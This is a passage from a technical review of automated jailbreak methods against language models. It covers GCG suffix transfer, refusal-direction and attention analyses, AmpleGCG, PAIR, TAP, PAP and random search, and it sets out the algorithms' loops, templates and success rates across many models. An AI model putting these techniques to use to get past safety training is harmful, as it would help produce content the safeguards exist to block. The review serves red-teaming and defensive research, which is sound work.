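The two experiments differed in several ways. Chao and colleagues used only one source model to make a separate suffix for each request, and tried only the suffixes that had worked on Vicuna. They also tested newer models, including the January 2024 preview of GPT-4 instead of the March 2023 version. Their judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, which missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators had identified in a trial. Zou and colleagues' phrase-matching rule missed 16%, but also counted 23% of the other answers as jailbreaks.

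The number of suffixes explains part of the drop on GPT-4, since even in 2023 the best single suffix reached only 34.5%. The judge may explain some of the rest. But a judge that misses jailbreaks should also lower the rate on GPT-3.5, and the 57% measured there is higher than any of the original short suffixes achieved. The change of GPT-4 version therefore probably caused much of the drop.

OpenAI knew about the attack before its publication in July 2023 and could have trained against it. However, *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) reports a 0% success rate for a standard universal suffix on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the resistance may not have been a response to the published attack. Liao and Sun judged success more strictly than Zou and colleagues, though, and tested only 50 requests.

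In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested transfer among 13 open models. They used the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models as sources, made three suffixes on each, and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers. The average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes did not transfer in either direction even between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13-billion-parameter version.

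Errors in running GCG don't explain this, because with the original judge and set-up, Meade and colleagues got results close to those of Zou and colleagues on the open models they retested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

Except for OpenChat-3.5, the resistant open models had all been through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. RLHF is one form of it. Models with only supervised fine-tuning on example answers were generally much easier to attack, though GPT-3.5 was also vulnerable despite having had RLHF.

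### Shared training

GPT-3.5 may be an exception because Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes Vicuna partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues suggested that the same had happened here, and that using copies of Claude or GPT-4 would test this explanation.

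Meade and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-2, fine-tuning the base model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy refused almost as reliably as the original, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of requests without a suffix. GCG still jailbroke the copy within the first few steps, but the suffixes it found barely worked on the original. Imitating the original's answers was therefore not enough to make the copy a useful source of suffixes against it.

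Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found more support for the idea. They compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure how similar two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity score is the overlap between the two sets of neighbours:

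$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

If two lists of 100 neighbours have 50 in common, for example, the overlap is 50/150, or one third.

They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Prompts also transferred well between some dissimilar models, but no highly similar pair showed poor transfer.

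Angell and colleagues also made models more similar on purpose. In one case they trained Qwen-2.5 7B on Llama-3.1 8B's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, adding some of Qwen's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. This made Qwen more similar to Llama, and jailbreaks built on the trained Qwen transferred better to Llama. The training used none of Llama's answers to harmful requests, so an attacker could collect suitable data from a closed model through ordinary use.

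These results are compatible with Meade and colleagues' failure on Llama-2, because imitation can raise the chance of transfer and still leave it very low on a resistant target. Angell and colleagues tested 33 jailbreak strategies, many of them quite unlike GCG, so their results are only indirect evidence about suffixes.

Some suffixes may transfer for a simpler reason, which is that parts of them can be readable. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of theirs contained, in effect, an instruction to repeat the request and begin with "Sure". Such fragments seemed more common when the search used several requests and models. Any model that follows instructions might act on them, whatever its training data.

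### Weakening the refusal signal

Other research examines what a suffix does inside a model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on one direction in its activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. This direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less. The paper's evidence about suffixes is thin. It analysed only one, on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, because suffixes that worked across requests and models were hard to find.

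Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied far more. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four models, then tried every suffix on the other requests. For each combination, they measured how far the suffix pushed the activation away from refusal:

$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v \rangle - \langle a_{\text{request+suffix}}, v \rangle$$

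Here $a$ is the activation at the end of the prompt, and angle brackets denote the dot product. In an invented two-dimensional example, let $v = (1, 0)$. If a suffix moves the activation from $(3, 1)$ to $(0.5, 2)$, the push is $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. The activation has also moved by 1 at right angles to the refusal direction, a shift that Ball and colleagues measured separately.

The strength of the push was the best overall predictor of success. A push one standard deviation larger was associated with odds of success about 21 times higher on Qwen-2.5-3B, 31 times on Vicuna-13B, 37 times on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 3 times on Llama-3.2-1B, with the other factors at their averages. On Vicuna, how strongly the request itself triggered the refusal direction mattered even more. Similarity between the request a suffix was made for and the one it was tried on made little difference.

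Most of this concerns transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only two models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2, the more resistant model, to Qwen than in the other direction. Push again predicted success on Qwen, but too few suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 to show any pattern.

The correlation is also partly expected, because the researchers measured the push just before the answer starts, when the model is about to refuse or comply. By then, a successful suffix would probably have reduced the refusal signal, however it worked. Changing the signal directly is a better test, and doing so had small effects. When Ball and colleagues altered GCG's loss to reward a stronger push on Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting.

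*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar result by splitting activations into separate features. Suffixes suppressed features associated with harm and refusal in a Gemma and a Llama model. The suffixes came from another collection because GCG itself was ineffective on both models.

### Capturing attention

The suffix could weaken the refusal signal by crowding out the request. In a language model, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced attention from the suffix to the chat markers between the user's message and the answer.

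The researchers made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. When the researchers blocked attention from the chat markers to the suffix, nearly all the successful jailbreaks failed. Most still failed when they also forced the model to begin with an affirmative phrase, so the suffix did more than produce that opening.

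Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They took a failed prompt and replaced the attention output at its chat markers with the output from a successful prompt for the same request. In most cases the model then complied. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the mechanism changed the model's behaviour.

They also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last chat marker. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreak instructions, while the request's own contribution fell sharply. Suffixes that contributed more tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer. Rewarding a larger contribution during the search raised the average share of requests a suffix worked on from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, from 2% to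 9% on Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5.

Weakening it had the opposite effect. The researchers took a set of prompts with a 60% attack success rate and scaled down the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the chat markers. The success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on general tests fell by at most about two percentage points. The attacker could not adapt the suffixes to the change.

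The attention and refusal findings fit together well, because a request that contributes little at the point where the answer begins gives the model less to recognise as harmful there. But Ben-Tov and colleagues were explaining why a suffix works on many requests, and extending that explanation to many models is still a guess. A suffix that dominates attention in Vicuna would have to do the same in GPT-3.5, which is more plausible if the two models represent text in similar ways. That similarity would connect both findings to shared training, but none of these studies tested the whole explanation.

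### Generating suffixes in bulk

GCG normally keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss, but Liao and Sun showed that many of the discarded suffixes also work. The loss is summed over the whole target phrase, so a low total can include a high loss on the first token. Suppose a ten-token phrase has a total loss of 3.0. If the loss is spread evenly, the first token has a probability of 74%. If the first token alone accounts for 2.55, its probability is only 8%, and the model will probably begin with a word such as "Sorry" instead and go on to refuse.

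When Liao and Sun tried every candidate from the search, the share of requests with at least one working suffix rose from 20% to 77% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used the successful suffixes to train AmpleGCG, a language model that generates suffixes for a given harmful request. It needs no gradients from the target model and produces 200 suffixes in about four seconds.

To test transfer, they trained a version on suffixes from the two Vicuna and two Guanaco models.

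| Suffixes tried per request | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from GCG | 12% | 0% |
| 140 from GCG | 56% | 2% |
| 200 from AmpleGCG | 92% | 6% |
| 400 from AmpleGCG | 98% | 12% |

A request counted as broken if any suffix worked, so much of the improvement comes from having more attempts. Keeping 140 suffixes from the same GCG search raised success on GPT-3.5 from 12% to 56%. The generator raised success further, but GPT-4 remained resistant even with 400 attempts per request.

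### Transfer to newer models

Recent results suggest that ordinary GCG suffixes rarely transfer between model families. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes optimised on Qwen3-4B, using only tasks on which the attack had already succeeded on that model. They still worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, suffixes made for a single task succeeded 1.9% of the time and universal ones 7.7%. Transfer within the Qwen family was much better, with respective rates of 25% and 36% on Qwen3-32B.

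That study tested prompt injection, which plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Resisting it is a different skill from refusing a harmful request, so the rates may not be exactly the same for jailbreaks. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested jailbreak suffixes, and those found on Mistral-7B never worked on the Gemma models it used.

Both studies took suffixes from a single small model, which is a weaker attack than generating hundreds of suffixes per request or first training a copy on the target's answers as Angell and colleagues did. The low rates show that a suffix borrowed from an unrelated open model is unlikely to work on these newer systems, but not how well the systems would resist an attacker who put more effort into transfer.

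## PAIR: having one language model write prompts against another

PAIR attacks a closed model directly, using only the text of its answers, so the attacker doesn't need a suffix that transfers from an open model. It automates what people had been doing by hand: writing a prompt, reading the refusal, working out what went wrong and trying again. A language model writes the prompts, so they are ordinary sentences.

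### The loop

PAIR uses an attacker model, the target and a judge. Chao and colleagues give the attacker standing instructions that state the harmful request and explain the task. The program then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes a prompt.
2. The program sends it to the target in a new conversation.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether the target complied.
4. If it did, the search stops. If not, the program adds the prompt, the answer and the verdict to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker tries again.

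In symbols, round $k$ is

$$P_k \sim q_A(C_{k-1}), \qquad R_k \sim q_T(P_k), \qquad C_k = C_{k-1} + [P_k, R_k, S_k]$$

where $q_A$ and $q_T$ are the attacker's and target's distributions over texts, $S_k$ is the judge's verdict and $C_k$ is the history after round $k$. The attacker's prompt depends on everything tried so far, while the target's answer depends only on the latest prompt.

Before each new prompt, the attacker writes a few sentences on why the last one failed and what to change. The attacker's instructions come in three versions, each using a different style of persuasion. Role-playing sets the request in a fiction, logical appeal argues that answering is reasonable, and authority endorsement invokes a respectable source. Each version includes examples and explains why they might work.

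### Thirty short conversations

The attacker model can get stuck on a bad idea in one conversation, so PAIR runs many at once. With $N$ conversations, called streams, of at most $K$ rounds each, it sends the target at most $N \cdot K$ prompts. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of 3 rounds, which gives the limit of 90 prompts.

The best split between fresh prompts and revisions depends on how much the attacker gains from reading a refusal. Suppose, as an invented example, that a first prompt has a 4% chance of working. Thirty independent first prompts then have a 71% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.96^{30}$), and ninety have a 97% chance. A second round is worth running only if a revised prompt is more likely to work than a fresh one.

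When Chao and colleagues ran the streams for 12 rounds against Vicuna, the first and second rounds produced the most jailbreaks, and later rounds added fewer and fewer. Beyond 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. The decline over the 12 rounds is partly because the easy requests succeed early, leaving only the hard ones for later rounds. But part of PAIR's success comes from sampling many different prompts, since first-round jailbreaks are found without any feedback.

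### Results and cost

The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The attacker was Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the judge was Llama Guard.

| Target | Success rate | Average prompts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 48% | 23.7 |
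| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude 1 (Instant 1.2) | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2 (2.1) | 0% | – |

On the same requests, GCG succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 2% on Llama-2, with about 256,000 trials each. PAIR did at least as well on both open models with a tiny fraction of the trials, though neither attack succeeded often on Llama-2. Llama Guard misses many real jailbreaks, so all these rates may be too low.

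The last column makes PAIR look more efficient than it is because it leaves out the failures. On GPT-4, the 48 successes averaged 23.7 prompts, but each of the 52 failures used all 90. That comes to about 58 prompts per request, or 121 per jailbreak found. This is still very few, but well above the twenty in the paper's title.

Against Vicuna, an average PAIR run took 34 seconds and cost about 3 cents in API fees. GCG took 1.8 hours on an A100 GPU and used 72 GB of its memory. PAIR needed only a CPU because the language models ran on other companies' servers. Vicuna was the easiest target, so 34 seconds is close to PAIR's best case.

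### What the attacker model contributes

Chao and colleagues compared three attacker models, always with Vicuna as the target. Mixtral had a success rate of 88%, Vicuna itself 78% and GPT-3.5 only 69%, although GPT-3.5 was a strong commercial model. The researchers suggested that GPT-3.5 did worse because its safety training made it less likely to write attack prompts, and because it did not allow prefilling, which made it harder to keep in the required output format.

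Removing the examples from the attacker's instructions lowered the success rate from 93% to 76% and made the prompts more direct and less inventive. Removing the written assessment of each failure lowered the rate to 87%, but that six-point drop could easily be chance, since the paper lists the same default set-up at 93% in this comparison and 88% in the main results.

The style of persuasion mattered more. Role-playing alone found 82 of the 88 Vicuna jailbreaks, and authority endorsement generally found the fewest.

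### Transfer of readable prompts

PAIR's prompts also worked on models they weren't written for. Chao and colleagues sent unchanged copies of the prompts that had succeeded against GPT-4 or Vicuna to the other target models.

| Prompts written for | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71% | 65% | – | 44% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
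| Vicuna | – | 52% | 27% | 25% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

PAIR's prompts written against Vicuna worked far better than GCG's Vicuna suffixes on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and slightly worse on GPT-3.5. GCG's suffixes had worked on only 4% of requests to GPT-4 and to Gemini Pro. Chao and colleagues attribute PAIR's better transfer to the prompts' meaning, which carries over between models trained on similar text, while a suffix of odd tokens may depend on one model's quirks. Prompts written against GPT-4 transferred better than those written against Vicuna, probably because GPT-4 is harder to jailbreak and so requires stronger prompts. Llama-2 and the Claude models resisted transferred prompts just as they had resisted direct attacks.

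### TAP: sharing progress between attempts

PAIR's 30 streams never learn from one another. If one gets a half-compliant answer, the other 29 carry on from their own refusals. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, addressed this with a method called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round:

1. For every conversation still in play, the attacker writes four different next prompts.
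2. An evaluator model deletes the ones that no longer ask for the same thing. If the request is how to cut down a stop sign, a prompt about repairing a fallen one is off topic.
3. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. Otherwise, the program keeps the ten conversations with the highest scores and drops the rest.

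TAP searches for at most ten rounds. It uses scores below 10 to choose which near-misses to develop further. Without the branching and the two deletion steps, TAP is a single PAIR stream.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two on 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator and final judge.

| Target | PAIR success | PAIR average prompts | TAP success | TAP average prompts |
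|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| PaLM-2 | 86% | 27.6 | 98% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

TAP did better than PAIR on every target, usually with fewer prompts. Claude 3 Opus was much harder to jailbreak than the GPT models, but a longer search still jailbroke it on most requests. The prompt counts include only prompts that reached the target, so they leave out the extra calls TAP makes to the attacker and evaluator for prompts it discards.

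Mehrotra and colleagues tested each change separately by removing it and attacking GPT-4 Turbo again. Without the off-topic check, success fell from 84% to 72% and the average number of prompts rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Off-topic prompts wasted trials and could take some of the ten places from good prompts. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search up to 40 times per request to make up for its smaller size. That is close to PAIR's 44%, so most of TAP's advantage comes from continuing the best conversations in several directions.

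TAP's extra search did not consistently make its prompts transfer better to other models. Of the prompts that had worked on GPT-4, 28 of TAP's 45 and 15 of PAIR's 30 also worked on Gemini Pro. On Claude 3 Opus, 5 of TAP's and 7 of PAIR's worked. None worked on Llama-2.

### PAP: persuasion without feedback

If many jailbreaks need no feedback, a good enough writer might succeed without it. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried this with persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They listed 40 persuasion techniques, ranging from logical appeal to threats, based on research in psychology, marketing and related fields. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using a named technique. Chao and colleagues later drew on this work for their own persuasion styles.

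The first version of the rewriter was trained on only 120 examples, all rewrites of a single request, yet it could rewrite requests on other subjects. Zeng and colleagues used it to test the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 with 33,600 prompts, covering 42 requests in 14 categories. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the strongest techniques, each succeeding over 60% of the time in some categories, while threats did poorly. The best technique also depended on the subject. Logical appeal worked well for unlicensed legal advice but less well for political campaigning, so a defender could not rely on blocking a few techniques.

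Authority endorsement did much better here than in PAIR, where it came last. The two studies used different attackers and targets, and PAIR's comparison included role-playing, which isn't one of the 40 techniques. Neither ranking is likely to hold for every model.

For the main test, Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewriter on 230 prompts that had worked. Each trial of PAP goes through the 40 techniques, each in a fresh conversation, until one succeeds. They gave PAIR 40 streams of three rounds so that its limit of 120 prompts per request matched that of three PAP trials combined.

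| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP, three trials | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, three rounds | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

With ten trials, PAP's success rate rose to 92% on Llama-2, 94% on GPT-3.5 and 92% on GPT-4. Ten trials allow up to 400 prompts per request, and trying prompts until one succeeds is a form of search, although Zeng and colleagues emphasise that PAP uses no specialised optimisation. The persuasive wording still seems to matter, because PAIR did much worse with the same number of prompts.

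PAIR's 30% success rate on Llama-2 is far above the 4% and 0% in the two earlier tests, so the absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up. Zeng and colleagues also suggested that more capable models may be easier to persuade, since the attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 in the early trials. But after three trials, the gap was one request out of 50.

### The attacker's ability against the target's

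*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, suggests the opposite. The researchers ran PAIR, TAP, PAP and one multi-turn attack on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, using 50 HarmBench requests. They first removed the attackers' own refusals by fine-tuning each on about 1,500 harmful examples. Such refusals probably held GPT-3.5 back in the PAIR experiments.

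They measured ability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and took the best result from the four attacks for each attacker-target pair. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets resisted better. For a given target, the log-odds of success rose roughly linearly with the attacker's lead in ability, so the success rate followed an S-shaped curve, falling quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker.

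Three Llama-2 models and Llama 3 8B were exceptions, resisting attacks far better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy safety training can make up for a lack of general ability, which would explain why PAIR worked on GPT-4 but did so badly on the less capable Llama-2. The attackers' scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than their scores in science and engineering.

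Panfilov and colleagues found that PAP did worse overall than PAIR and TAP at the same number of prompts, but they used HarmBench's version of PAP, which differs from the original.

If the pattern holds, a PAIR result soon goes out of date. A deployed model becomes easier to attack as better open-weight attackers appear, and a newer target may resist attackers from 2023 mostly because those attackers are weak. Panfilov and colleagues expect human attackers to become less successful for the same reason. Their forecast represents a person's ability by a fixed benchmark score, so it ignores what people learn from one another and from published attacks.

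### Results on 2026 models

Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, tested PAIR and TAP on three smaller commercial models, using 100 AdvBench requests and allowing only 10 prompts per request. PAIR succeeded on 39% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini, 22% to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 2% to Claude Haiku 5.5. TAP succeeded on 67%, 62% and 15%, respectively. The attacker was Mixtral, which Chao and colleagues had used more than two years earlier, so a current attacker would probably do better. The paper also introduces a method in which a judge reports how specific and complete each answer is and identifies which of the two the attacker should improve. This method succeeded on 78%, 66% and 19% of requests.

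*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the largest test on leading models, with 7,826 harmful requests and three Anthropic models. The attackers were open-weight Qwen models with their refusals removed. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if the attack's own scorer flagged it and at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, then agreed.

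| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (part of the requests only) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play | 0.2% | 0.04% | not run |

Fixed disguises such as Base64, which had some success on GPT-4 in 2023, now fail almost every time. An attacker model that writes a new prompt for each request still succeeds on some. TAP failed on more than 91% of the requests, although Franco calls the models "reliably breakable". Success rates vary a lot by subject. For example, TAP succeeded on 18.6% of child-safety requests to Opus 4.8.

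The searches were also small. With Franco's settings, TAP sends at most about 24 prompts per request, far fewer than the original version allows. About half of its successes on the two Fable models came in the first step, before the attacker had received any answer, and the yield fell sharply by the third step.

Strict judging cut PAIR's measured success rate on Opus 4.8 from about 49% to 7.7%, because the panel upheld only 15.5% of the answers that the attack's own scorer had flagged as jailbreaks. The panel saw only flagged answers, so it could correct false positives but not find jailbreaks the scorer had missed.

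Fable 5 resisted TAP better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it more often gave no answer. Across TAP and PAP, Opus 4.8 returned some text 91% of the time, Fable 5.1 76% and Fable 5 only 56%. Among attempts that got an answer, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. An empty reply still stops an attack, but it may also mean the model rejects more harmless requests, which Franco did not test.

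PAP's increase from 0.4% on Fable 5 to 7.6% on Fable 5.1 remains when empty replies are excluded. Some of the increase may be due to the newer Qwen model that Franco used as the attacker in the later tests. He considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size.

### How much the history helps

None of these jailbreak tests gave the attacker the same number of tries with and without its history. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) did so in a test of agent security. Its targets are models doing office-style tasks, and the attacker uses prompt injection, hiding text in the material they work on to try to make them leak a password or approve something they shouldn't. Because the test measures prompt injection, its success rates are weak evidence of how often these models can be jailbroken.

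Jain and colleagues tested an attack close to PAIR, in which an attacker model sees the earlier prompts, answers and scores, while the target starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in 21 scenarios. On the first attempt, the attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the target. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time according to the abstract published for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, or 7.9% to 16.8% according to the revised full paper. The success rate was still rising at round 15.

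The low success rate in the first round contrasts with the early successes in Chao and colleagues' and Franco's experiments. This is partly because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds.

Their direct test of the history is more informative. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the target's answers succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while one without that history succeeded in none of 36. Both had a limit of 15 attempts. So repeated guessing was not enough in these scenarios, though it seems to account for a good part of PAIR's success on jailbreaks.

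Jain and colleagues also let the target remember the earlier rounds. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, the attack succeeded in 17 of 54 runs, down from 31. When they rewrote the instructions to suit a continuing conversation, it succeeded in 8. An attacker can usually avoid this disadvantage by opening a new conversation for every prompt, as PAIR does.

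## Random search using token probabilities

Random search needs neither gradients nor a second language model. Andriushchenko and colleagues put the harmful request into a fixed template, add a suffix and keep changing the suffix at random. After each change, they check the log-probability that the answer will begin with a compliant word such as "Sure".

### The template and the search

The template consists of hand-written rules, followed by the request and the suffix. The rules specify how the model should open its answer and lay out the rest. Andriushchenko and colleagues refined them one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tried the result on other models. They adapted the attack to some models but never to individual requests, so they used each template for all 50 AdvBench requests in their tests.

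The search starts with a suffix of 25 tokens and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the suffix and replace a few neighbouring tokens there with random ones.
2. Send the whole prompt to the target and read the log-probability of "Sure" as the first token of the answer.
3. Keep the change if the log-probability has risen. Otherwise, undo it.

If $s_t$ is the current suffix, $s'$ the changed one and $G$ the request inside its template, then

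$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s' & \text{if } \log p(\text{Sure} \mid G, s') > \log p(\text{Sure} \mid G, s_t) \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here are four steps on a five-token suffix, with invented numbers:

| Step | Suffix tried | Log-probability of "Sure" | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | lamp river stone seven green | −6.2 | 0.2% | – |
| 1 | lamp paper cloud seven green | −6.9 | 0.1% | Undo |
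| 2 | lamp river stone north wheel | −4.8 | 0.8% | Keep |
| 3 | glass tower stone north wheel | −5.1 | 0.6% | Undo |
| 4 | lamp river copper maple wheel | −2.3 | 10% | Keep |

The suffix in step 3 is better than the one the search started with but worse than the one from step 2, so the search discards it. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. The attack therefore allows up to 10 runs of up to 10,000 steps each, though one run was usually enough.

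Zou and colleagues avoided aiming GCG at the first token alone, because a suffix can make "Sure" likely by changing the subject. The template reduces that risk by spelling out the response's opening sentence, including the request. Even so, Andriushchenko and colleagues often saw very long suffixes, of 60 tokens for example, lead a model to answer an unrelated request after "Sure".

In a comparison of suffix lengths on Gemma-7B, with 1,000 steps for each, 25 tokens worked best. Longer suffixes reached a lower log-probability on average, probably because the larger space is harder to search, although in principle having more tokens to adjust should let them do at least as well. Targeting "certainly" or "exactly" instead of "Sure" did not improve the results.

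### Compared with GCG

One step of random search takes a single forward pass, while one step of GCG takes 512 forward passes and one backward pass. Random search tests at most 100,000 candidates per request, against GCG's 256,000. Skipping the backward pass also saves memory, because the intermediate results needed to calculate gradients don't have to be stored. Random search can also attack a model running on another company's server, provided the company returns log-probabilities.

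Random search is slower per candidate, however. Andriushchenko and colleagues took 20.9 minutes to run 4,000 steps on Llama-3-8B with one A100, or about 0.3 seconds per candidate. Zhao and colleagues' timing for GCG on Llama-2-7B works out at about 0.02 seconds per candidate. GCG can test candidates in large batches, whereas each change in random search depends on the result of the previous one. The comparison is rough because the models and software differed.

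Random search also wastes more of its trials, as Geisler and colleagues' tests and the *Claudini* ranking showed. Its high success rates must therefore depend a lot on where the search begins.

### Self-transfer

Random search needs a long series of small improvements if it starts from a poor suffix, such as one that gives "Sure" a log-probability of −12, or about 0.0006%. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid this by running the search on an easy request and then using the resulting suffix as the starting point for harder ones. They call this self-transfer because the suffix is reused across requests to the same model. Jia and colleagues did much the same for GCG.

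With self-transfer, most requests took fewer than 200 steps, and fewer than one in ten took 4,000. Sometimes the suffix worked on a new request without further search.

The suffixes also transferred to some extent between sizes of Llama-2, such as from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one, though running a new search on each size gave the best results. Meade and colleagues had found no transfer of GCG suffixes between those two models. The template may explain the difference, since it stays the same on both models and contributes to the jailbreak.

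Self-transfer can make the attack seem to take less effort than it does. The leaderboard in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lists random search at an average of 25 queries against Llama-2-7B behind a perplexity filter, which rejects odd-looking text. That attack used suffixes already obtained by self-transfer, and the count apparently leaves out the search that produced them. Boreiko and colleagues' measure of computation has the same problem. By that measure, looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a list would take no computation, and they note that random search also relies on prompts and suffixes prepared in advance.

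### What each part contributes

Andriushchenko and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if GPT-4, as judge, rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. They ran the Llama models with Meta's safety-focused system prompt.

| Target | Template alone | With random search | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat and 70B-Chat | 0% | – | 100% |
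| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, shortened template | 70% | 100% | – |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 100% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, default template | 0% | Little change | – |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | – | 100% |

The 50% for Llama-2-7B comes from the paper's table of results; its text gives 48%.

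Which parts of the attack were needed depended on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Nemotron-4-340B, a much larger open model from Nvidia, complied with every request using the template alone, so the search was unnecessary. The template alone never worked on the Llama models. Adding a search from scratch was enough for Llama-3-8B, where self-transfer only made the search faster. On Llama-2-7B, the search failed half the time until self-transfer gave it a better starting point.

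Even when a template scores 0% alone, it can affect how well random search works. On Llama-2-7B, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried another template, which shows the model an example of a harmful answer to imitate. Like the default template, it scored 0% alone, but with search and self-transfer it reached only 76%, less than the default did. The template's effect is clearest on GPT-4o, where random search hardly helped the default template but a custom one succeeded on 72% of requests before any search. The paper reports no search without a template, so its results don't show how often a suffix found by random search would succeed by itself.

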